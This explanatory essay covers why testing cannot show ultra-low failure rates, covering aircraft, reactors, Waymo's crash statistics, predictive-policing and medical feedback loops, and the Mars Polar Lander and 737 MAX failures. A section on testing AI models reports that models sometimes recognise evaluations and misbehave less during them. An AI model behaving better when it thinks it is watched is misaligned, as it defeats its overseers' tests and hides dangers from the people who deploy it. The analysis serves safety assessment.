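By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure is about 3/n per hour. For the traffic light that might turn both roads green, ten years without this fault show only, at 95% confidence, that it occurs less than once every 3.3 years on average. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

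The targets for critical systems are far lower. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the most frequently quoted target is for airliners, at fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand units.

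Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system allowed one failure in 10^10 hours. The average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini agreed, and added that even if engineers built a system this reliable, they would not know it until the system had been used a very great deal.

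Testing works well for more modest targets. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so testers can run it through repeated simulated emergencies. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they need 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software was more reliable than that. Requirements have since become stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) mentions a proposed British reactor whose protection system had to fail no more than once in a billion demands.

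### Attempts to shorten the wait

One way to predict a program's reliability is to plot how fast it improves as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. Over six successive versions of one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bug fixes, but the average wait for the 23rd bug to appear would be 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

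Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10^-12. Each version's failure rate is high enough to measure, so testers could calculate the system's failure rate without waiting for the whole system to fail.

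Versions of a program written by different people do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would imply. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two given versions would both fail on one input in a million, but in this example they both fail on one in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%).

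Testers can't easily check whether the versions fail independently, either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Using separate versions does make software more reliable, but it doesn't let anyone calculate how reliable the software is.

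### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test record, but engineers usually know more than that. Bayesian statistics lets them start with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who knows nothing beforehand. After T clean hours, her probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing is

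T / (T + t)

So after 1,000 clean hours, she gives even odds on another 1,000 but only 0.1% on another million. In the simplest version with prior knowledge, this becomes

(b + T) / (b + T + t)

Here b measures how reliable she thought the system was before the test, as if she had already watched it run for b hours without failure. To give even odds that it will run a million more hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, she needs b = 999,000, so nearly all her confidence comes from what she believed before the test.

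The source of the prior therefore matters. A company might base it on its development method having succeeded every time so far. If the observer again starts from ignorance, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Ten successes in ten projects give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next will fail. Even that estimate depends on the new project being like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between pieces of software.

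Formal proofs can also provide evidence. Littlewood and Strigini observe in their 2011 article that a proof is evidence that a program has no faults of a certain kind, rather than that it fails less than once in a given number of hours. An engineer who is 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults can be 99% sure that it won't fail dangerously, however long it runs. But to justify the 99%, she would want to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects those figures.

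DO-178B, the aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini discussed in draft, set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because its writers found no method of estimation they could trust. They called for good development practice instead, which may well produce safe software but doesn't show that the software meets the 10^-9 target.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

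In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are at least this safe. If there were no deaths, the cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or 275 million, miles. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

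Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is harder. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same test for reported injuries needs only 161 million miles.

Derek Jones, who also criticized the study on verified distributed systems, called one of the report's figures silly because it assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 driving an hour a day could cover in 14 years the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to justify mass operation before allowing it, whereas Jones's fleet would provide the evidence only after the public had taken the risk. Strigini noted that most types of airliner have similarly turned out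 to be very safe, but a regulator still has to decide whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, now has a long record from after release. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they had 95% fewer crashes that caused death or serious injury than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. Its figures imply about 3 of the serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of 3 is statistically uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 8.8, which is still 85% below 58.

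This is strong evidence that the cars have been involved in far fewer injuries than human drivers would have been on those streets. It is much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because Waymo's headline comparison combines them with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would barely have driven far enough to suggest that the difference was more than luck.

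The company compiled the comparison itself, but it takes its crash counts from reports that a federal regulator requires, and it publishes the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, describes the method. The most questionable step is an allowance for the 32% of human injury crashes thought to go unreported to police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, does not adjust for time of day, and covers cities with hardly any snow.

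### Software updates and new cities

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini acknowledges that this is normally false but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that fails even when nothing changes is certainly too optimistic.

A software update usually makes a car safer, but it can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Strictly, the count of clean miles restarts with each new version. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, and the fleet was adding about 50 million every three months. At that pace a new version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably replace it before then.

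The Bayesian approach keeps the earlier miles as prior evidence, with a discount, because most of the software stays the same. For example, an engineer who is 95% confident that the old version met a target, and 95% confident that the update made nothing worse, can be about 90% confident that the new version meets it. Her confidence in the update must come from evidence other than the old mileage, such as an analysis of what changed. Strigini reports that he and his colleagues have worked on refining this reasoning, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

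Moving to a new city has a similar effect. Even for human drivers, serious crashes are about four times as frequent per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, on Waymo's figures. Waymo's advantage also varies, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. In three areas its cars had no serious crashes at all, so the rule of three shows what each record can support by itself:

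| Area | Miles (millions) | Upper bound for Waymo, serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the cars are clearly safer than human drivers by this measure, and in Austin they barely pass. Waymo's table also lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same record. People who believe the cars are safer in Atlanta are relying on data from the other cities, which is reasonable as long as Atlanta's roads are not very different, though the same argument would be weaker for a city with snow.

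### Adding up the risks of the parts

When a system fails too rarely for engineers to measure its failure rate directly, they can measure how often its parts fail and calculate how often the whole system would. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each event and combine these probabilities.

Take an invented chemical tank in which the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years. Either of two valves can then shut off the inflow, and each fails to close one time in 1,000. If the valves fail independently, the tank bursts with a probability per year of

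0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10^-7

Testers can measure how often the valves fail in a few thousand trials, instead of watching the tank for millions of years. But if both valves need compressed air from the same supply, and that supply fails once in 10,000 demands, then at 0.1 demands per year it adds 0.1 × 0.0001 = 10^-5 failures per year, a hundred times the first figure.

Leveson objects that a PRA usually counts the ways parts break and leaves out errors in the design and requirements, as well as dangerous interactions between working parts. Suppose the valves are set to close at 10 bar, but the factory now stores a liquid that becomes explosive at 6 bar. The tank blows up with every part working, and the calculation doesn't cover this. A table of brake failure rates would also have left out the cause of the Airbus accident at Warsaw, since none of the brakes had broken. Littlewood and Strigini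 also note that conventional reliability assessments ignore design faults, although these appear to cause many accidents in complex systems. Even the 10^-9 target for airliners excluded software faults.

An analyst could add a line for "the design is wrong", but she would have little basis for the number. She can at least calculate how much it matters. Let A be the statement that the model's assumptions hold. If she pessimistically supposes that an accident follows whenever they don't, then

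P(accident) ≤ P(accident if A is true) + P(A is false)

If the first term is 10^-7 and the chance that some assumption is wrong is one in 1,000, the bound is about one in 1,000. Making the valves ten times more reliable would hardly change it. The bound is cautious, since many false assumptions do no harm, but it shows that a very small calculated probability can be a poor guide to the actual risk.

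PRA is easier to defend as a way of comparing risks. In the tank example, it shows the engineer that the shared air supply accounts for 99% of the calculated risk, so she should give one valve its own supply before she buys better valves. She can reach that conclusion without believing the total. Writing out the calculation also makes the assumption of independence explicit, so a colleague who knows about the air pipes can challenge it.

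Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults because they think such numbers tempt people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about how to certify a system are disagreeing about which method leaves fewer accidents, and that probability is the natural way to discuss that question. They count it as a benefit if the calculation shows that there are limited grounds for confidence. This is a good argument against abandoning numbers, but it doesn't answer Leveson's objection to a manager reading 10^-7 as the chance that the tank will explode.

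### Testing in simulation

Simulation can shorten the wait, since computers are now fast enough to run billions of simulated hours. Kalra and Paddock list it among the methods that should supplement road tests. But Smith's point about simulation applies here too, and the rule of three gives a bound only on failures in the simulated world.

Suppose a control system runs for three billion simulated hours without failing. This gives an upper bound of 10^-9 per hour on its failure rate in simulation. If real operation includes situations that the simulator lacks and the system can't handle, and one arises every ten million hours, the real failure rate is at least 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the bound. Finding out how often such situations arise requires watching the real system for tens of millions of hours.

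The simulation also needs a test oracle, a program that decides whether each result was correct. An oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the true bound. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that when computing is cheap, doubts about the oracle and the rest of the test equipment matter more than the length of the test.

Simulation is still useful for finding faults. A crash in a simulator is worth investigating even if the simulator is crude, and engineers can repeat it as often as they like without hurting anyone.

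### Tests of AI models

Developers test AI models before release by giving them questions and tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

Part of the gap arises because tests cover far fewer tasks than customers run. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious error. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, the test result is consistent with as many as 3,000 serious errors daily. This assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers ask for, which is doubtful for a general-purpose model that people use in ways its developer never considered. Developers also update models often, so test results become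 outdated, as they do for cars.

Unlike valves or brakes, AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The same report finds that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Researchers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and in some experiments the models misbehaved less often when they did so. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, but when experimenters weakened the internal signals linked to recognising a test, misbehaviour became more frequent in some cases.

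The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model breaks an important rule in one out of 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the rule in those. It would have a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, compared with 5% for a model that has the same failure rate but can't recognise tests. If it recognised every test, it would never fail one, however many were run.

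Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They then have to show that the model can't distinguish the tests from real use, and a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Monitoring the model in actual use avoids this problem, but it finds failures only after they have affected someone.

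## Why is it hard to model the people and organisations around a system?

Testers usually give an AI model a complete question and mark its answer. In real use, a person decides what to type, reads the reply and acts on it, and each step can go wrong. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the person makes.

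### Medical advice with and without a user

The team, mostly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They collected 600 answers per group.

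They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a second language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a model did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

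Information got lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. About a third of these were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

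The usual tests did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, even where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. The simulated users did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. How often simulated users named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

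The participants were not ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms differently. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a model that already names a relevant condition 95% of the time has little room to improve by learning more medicine, so any large gain would have to come from its conversation with the user. Measuring that gain would require another trial with real users.

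### Patrols that confirm their own records

Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change the data that developers use for its next version. Dobbe's example was crime-prediction software that learns from arrests. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

In an invented example, two districts have the same amount of crime, and a patrol records a crime on one visit in ten. For historical reasons, the police have 60 records from district A and 40 from district B. Each day the software sends out one patrol, choosing each district with probability proportional to its records. Over 1,000 days it sends about 600 patrols to A and 400 to B, which add about 60 and 40 new records. The totals are now about 120 and 80, so the software still sends about 60% of patrols to A. A manager who checks the new records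 will find the same 60/40 split that the software predicted, even though the districts have equal crime.

Collecting more data doesn't correct this. Ensign and colleagues show that when two districts have equal crime rates, the share of patrols each gets in the long run is random, with probabilities that depend only on the starting records. When the rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, almost all patrols eventually go to the district with more crime.

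The process can take a very long time. If those two districts start level, and we ignore chance variation, the quieter one's records must grow more than three billion-fold before the other gets 90% of the visits. It is faster if the software discards old records, as real systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and discarding 1% of records each day. One district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

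Crime reports from residents help reduce the error, because they don't depend on where the patrols go. If these reports count as much as the patrols' own records, and residents report crime in proportion to how much there is, the formula in the paper gives that Oakland district about 60% of patrols. That error is small, but the assumption about how residents report crime is generous.

The paper also proposes a correction, discarding a larger share of the records from places that patrols visit more. In the invented example, the software would keep 40% of the new records from A and 60% of those from B, leaving 24 from each, which correctly indicates equal crime. The correction worked in simulations, including some with the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program. It may fail if officers in one district record offences that officers in the other ignore, because the remaining records would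 still misrepresent crime.

### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose that the percentage of borrowers who default is 4 plus half the percentage that the bank predicted. If the bank predicts 4%, then 6% default. It retrains its model and predicts 6%, but then 7% default. The next rounds give 7.5% and 7.75%, and the figure approaches 8%, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. If borrowers reacted more strongly, so that defaults were 4 plus 1.2 times the prediction, the same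 first prediction of 4% would lead to default rates of 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and they would keep rising.

The general result uses three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best ones.

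Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

With squared error, β and γ are equal in the bank example, so the multiplier for the borrowers' reaction has to be below 1.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. A navigation app that sends everyone down whichever road was clear yesterday can cause a jam on a different road each day. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one settles in a wider range of problems.

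A stable model can still be a bad one. At 8% the bank's predictions are accurate, but half of the defaults result from its own interest rates. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can also be far from the best one by the forecaster's own measure of error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the odds of a biased coin move towards whatever somebody forecasts. With suitable figures, retraining settles on a 75% forecast of heads, which is exactly right. A forecast of 83% would raise the true chance of heads only to 77%, but its average squared error would be smaller because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A lender that cares only about accuracy could similarly gain by making its customers more predictable, whether or not they end up better off.

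The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That assumption would fail if borrowers gradually learned what the model rewards. The bank also has to find out how strongly borrowers react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records, but they simulated the borrowers' reactions.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals use predictions of survival to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

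With invented figures, the six-month survival rates might be as follows:

| Tumour | Before, everyone treated | After, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

Researchers often judge such a model by its discrimination, which is the probability that a random survivor had a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. If the two groups are equally large, discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model seems to have improved even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

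van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting with two groups of patients. If a treatment helps both groups, and a hospital that used to treat everyone now treats only the group with the better forecast, discrimination never falls and the other group always does worse. The reverse can also happen. If doctors start giving a preventive drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and it works, many of the predicted heart attacks don't occur and the model looks worse.

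A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual rates, would have caught the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients of whom 30% survived. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. Retraining can also hide a problem from this check. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients don't get ECMO and die, and the retrained model gives the next ones a 0% chance, which is accurate as long as nobody offers them ECMO.

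Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) explains that even a prophecy that doesn't change the outcome prevents doctors from learning whether it was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which would only partly solve the problem. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials in which some hospitals or wards use the model and others don't. These trials are slow and expensive, but they compare what happens to patients rather than measuring how well the model predicts.

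The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are hypothetical, so they don't show how often deployed models cause this kind of harm. But doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment for patients with a poor outlook.

### Work as written and work as done

Engineers who model an organisation often start from its written procedures. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished these "normative" procedures from the "effective" ones that people actually follow. Trade unions rely on the difference when they call a work-to-rule, in which staff slow a service by following every rule exactly.

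Suppose a rule requires an official to spend six minutes reviewing each decision an AI system proposes, and the system proposes 150 a day. The reviews would take 15 hours. An official with an eight-hour day has to skim most of them or skip some, so a risk assessment that assumes six minutes of careful review per case is wrong from the start. Stricter rules would not give the official more time. Watching the work for a week would reveal the problem, although people may follow the rules more closely while someone is watching.

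In 1997 Rasmussen claimed that organisations tend to move predictably towards higher risk. Managers look for ways to cut costs, and workers for ways to save effort. Both push the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

People who skip a safety check notice the time they save every day, but almost never notice the extra risk. Suppose that a second check on a drug dose takes five minutes and catches a serious error once in 2,000 doses. Nurses who skip it for 200 doses save almost 17 hours and have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. If the hospital has other safeguards, they may catch the occasional error, which makes the skipped check look even less necessary.

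Official paperwork may not record a change in how people work. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, observe that organisations can come to treat risk-management activities as ends in themselves. They add that risk models rarely account for maintenance, including the work of keeping people disciplined about following procedures that seem unnecessary.

Rasmussen's claim is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from accident investigations. An investigator who finds cost-cutting before every accident doesn't know how many organisations cut costs and had no accidents. Airlines have competed hard on price for decades while their fatal accident rate has fallen, so cost pressure doesn't always lead to more accidents. The claim also predicts the direction of change, but not when a failure will happen or what will fail. Managers can still use it to watch for that change.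 Dobbe recommends audits and systems for reporting problems, but warns that people won't report problems if they fear their reports will be used against them.

### Choosing what to represent

Even an engineer who has observed the work carefully must decide what to put in the model. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues name five mistakes that designers make when they try to build fair software. They call them traps:

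- Framing: the designer models the algorithm but not the people and institutions that act on its output.
- Portability: she reuses a system in a setting for which nobody designed it.
- Formalism: she replaces a contested idea such as fairness with a formula that can't capture its full meaning.
- Ripple effect: she overlooks how the new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
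- Solutionism: she doesn't consider that the best answer may involve no new technology.

The framing trap is easy to fall into because a model can perform well even when it leaves out the people and organisations around it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool that estimates children's body measurements from photographs, so that a large public school system can identify those who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Getting approval and access to collect data in more schools took over six months longer, and wider use also depended on having qualified staff to whom schools could refer the children. A test of the tool's accuracy would not have shown the delay or the need for staff.

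The choice of what to predict also matters. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the American system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm could predict costs accurately and still underestimate how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

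According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that using costs as a measure was hiding it. After Obermeyer's team found the problem, they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. The mistake was therefore fairly easy to correct, but only after somebody had compared costs with the patients' illnesses.

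### Two Dutch systems for detecting fraud

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected that the law "in no way provides information on the factual data" that could justify a finding of increased risk. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not assess it. The court therefore ruled on secrecy and privacy, and did not determine how accurate SyRI was.

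In the childcare-benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, by Dobbe's count. Many fell deeply into debt and some lost their homes. The tax administration used a risk-classification model separate from SyRI, though Dobbe discusses the two cases together. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that it was unlawful and discriminatory for this model to use whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator.

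Dobbe analyses the scandal with a scheme from system safety, in which whoever controls a process needs the power to act, a way to observe the process, a model of how it behaves, and goals that include safety constraints. The tax administration had the power to stop payments and demand money back. But it relied on illegitimate inputs, it had no effective safeguard against false accusations, and its model left out what they do to a family. A suitable constraint would have been that no family has to repay anything until an official has found evidence and the family has had a fair chance to answer it.

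Dobbe also writes that AI systems clearly played a central role in causing the harm. The official findings support a more limited claim. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had applied the law in an all-or-nothing way, so a small mistake could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. It blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the administrative courts. The software helped decide which families officials examined, but the harsh rules and weak legal protection made an examination ruinous. A less biased risk model would have spread the accusations more evenly, but they would still have been unfair.

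### What can be predicted about people

There is a good case that social behaviour can be modelled. Insurers predict next year's claims well enough to stay in business, and power companies forecast demand every day. Some of the evidence against modelling people also relies on modelling them. Ensign and colleagues model where patrols go, and Rasmussen's claim is a prediction about organisations.

Much of this success comes from large numbers, as with car charging in a million households. If each person in a city of a million has a 1% chance of going to an emergency department in a given week, and they act independently, the number who go will be between about 9,800 and 10,200 in 95% of weeks. A hospital can therefore plan its staffing, but these figures are almost no help in predicting whether a particular resident will come.

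Detailed data about individuals may do little to improve predictions about their lives. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of a competition in which 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction, for several thousand American families. The teams had thousands of facts about each family's earlier life. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

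Forecasts of totals fail when something affects everyone at once. If a flu outbreak raises each resident's chance of needing the hospital from 1% to 1.5%, the hospital gets 15,000 patients instead of 10,000, and the city's large population doesn't reduce the error. The forecast itself can also affect everyone at once. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a news report that oil will cost $20 more next week, which makes people buy immediately and drives the price up further. Forecasts of totals work best when people act separately, conditions stay much the same, and few people react to the forecast.

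Many organisations are too small and too closely connected for this kind of averaging. Dobbe notes that such systems are not random enough to treat with statistics alone. Thirty nurses on a ward, for instance, learn shortcuts from one another, so their mistakes don't cancel out the way thirty strangers' mistakes might.

A statistic that is accurate for a group can also mislead people who apply it to individuals. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 families claiming a benefit are cheating, and that a risk score flags 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest families. It flags 180 cheats and 980 honest families, so about 84% of the families it flags have done nothing wrong. A tax office could use these figures to decide how many inspectors to hire, but it would need evidence about a particular family before demanding money from them.

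## Could past accidents have been foreseen?

A model can leave out a fact because nobody knows it, or because the people who know it did not write the model. The first problem calls for research and the second for better communication. Accident investigations give some evidence about which is more common. The four cases below cover whether the parts met their specifications, whether anyone knew of the danger beforehand, and, if so, why that knowledge did not prevent the failure.

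### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, a mission managed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The review board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, traces the likely cause to the landing legs.

The lander was to descend on its engines and shut them off within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, to avoid tipping over. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs registered the touchdown. But the legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly report a touchdown. The software then did the following:

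1. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive.
2. It kept this record after the false signal had stopped.
3. At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was giving a false signal at that moment. None was, so it accepted them all as healthy.
4. It found the old record of a touchdown and shut off the engines.

At 40 metres the lander was falling at 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so without engines it would have hit the ground at

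√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned speed was 2.4. Engineers prevented the fault in the next lander's software by adding one line, which cleared the old record.

A false signal that lasts 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal longer than that. However, the lost lander sent no data during its descent, and John Casani, who chaired the review board, told Congress that other causes therefore remained possible (Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*).

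The sensors behaved as their testers expected. The software was required not to use the sensor data until the lander was near the ground. Before then, it recorded the data but did not act on them, so whether it met its specification depends on whether recording data counts as using them.

Engineers knew about the false signals. According to JPL, the software was supposed to ignore them, but the written requirement did not describe them, and the programmers did not properly account for them. A later summary, NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), adds that no test plan included checking the software against such signals. After a test of the legs, engineers also corrected the sensors' wiring but did not repeat the full test.

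NASA had one more chance to catch the fault. It had lost another Mars spacecraft that September, so more than 50 senior engineers reviewed what could go wrong with the landing. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possibility, but the contractor's account of the software and its testing reassured them. The contractor was wrong about how the software worked.

Other warnings did lead to action. Before the landing, Furniss reported in the aviation press that investigators had found the descent engine might get too cold to work properly, and that controllers would turn on heaters several hours early. An outside panel estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

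### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave readings that the nose was too high.

MCAS responded as its designers intended to the sensor reading it received, but the reading was wrong. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the first aircraft was off by 21 degrees after a faulty repair. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

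Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and correct it within about four seconds. It therefore rated the danger as less than catastrophic, so the certification rules allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. But a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

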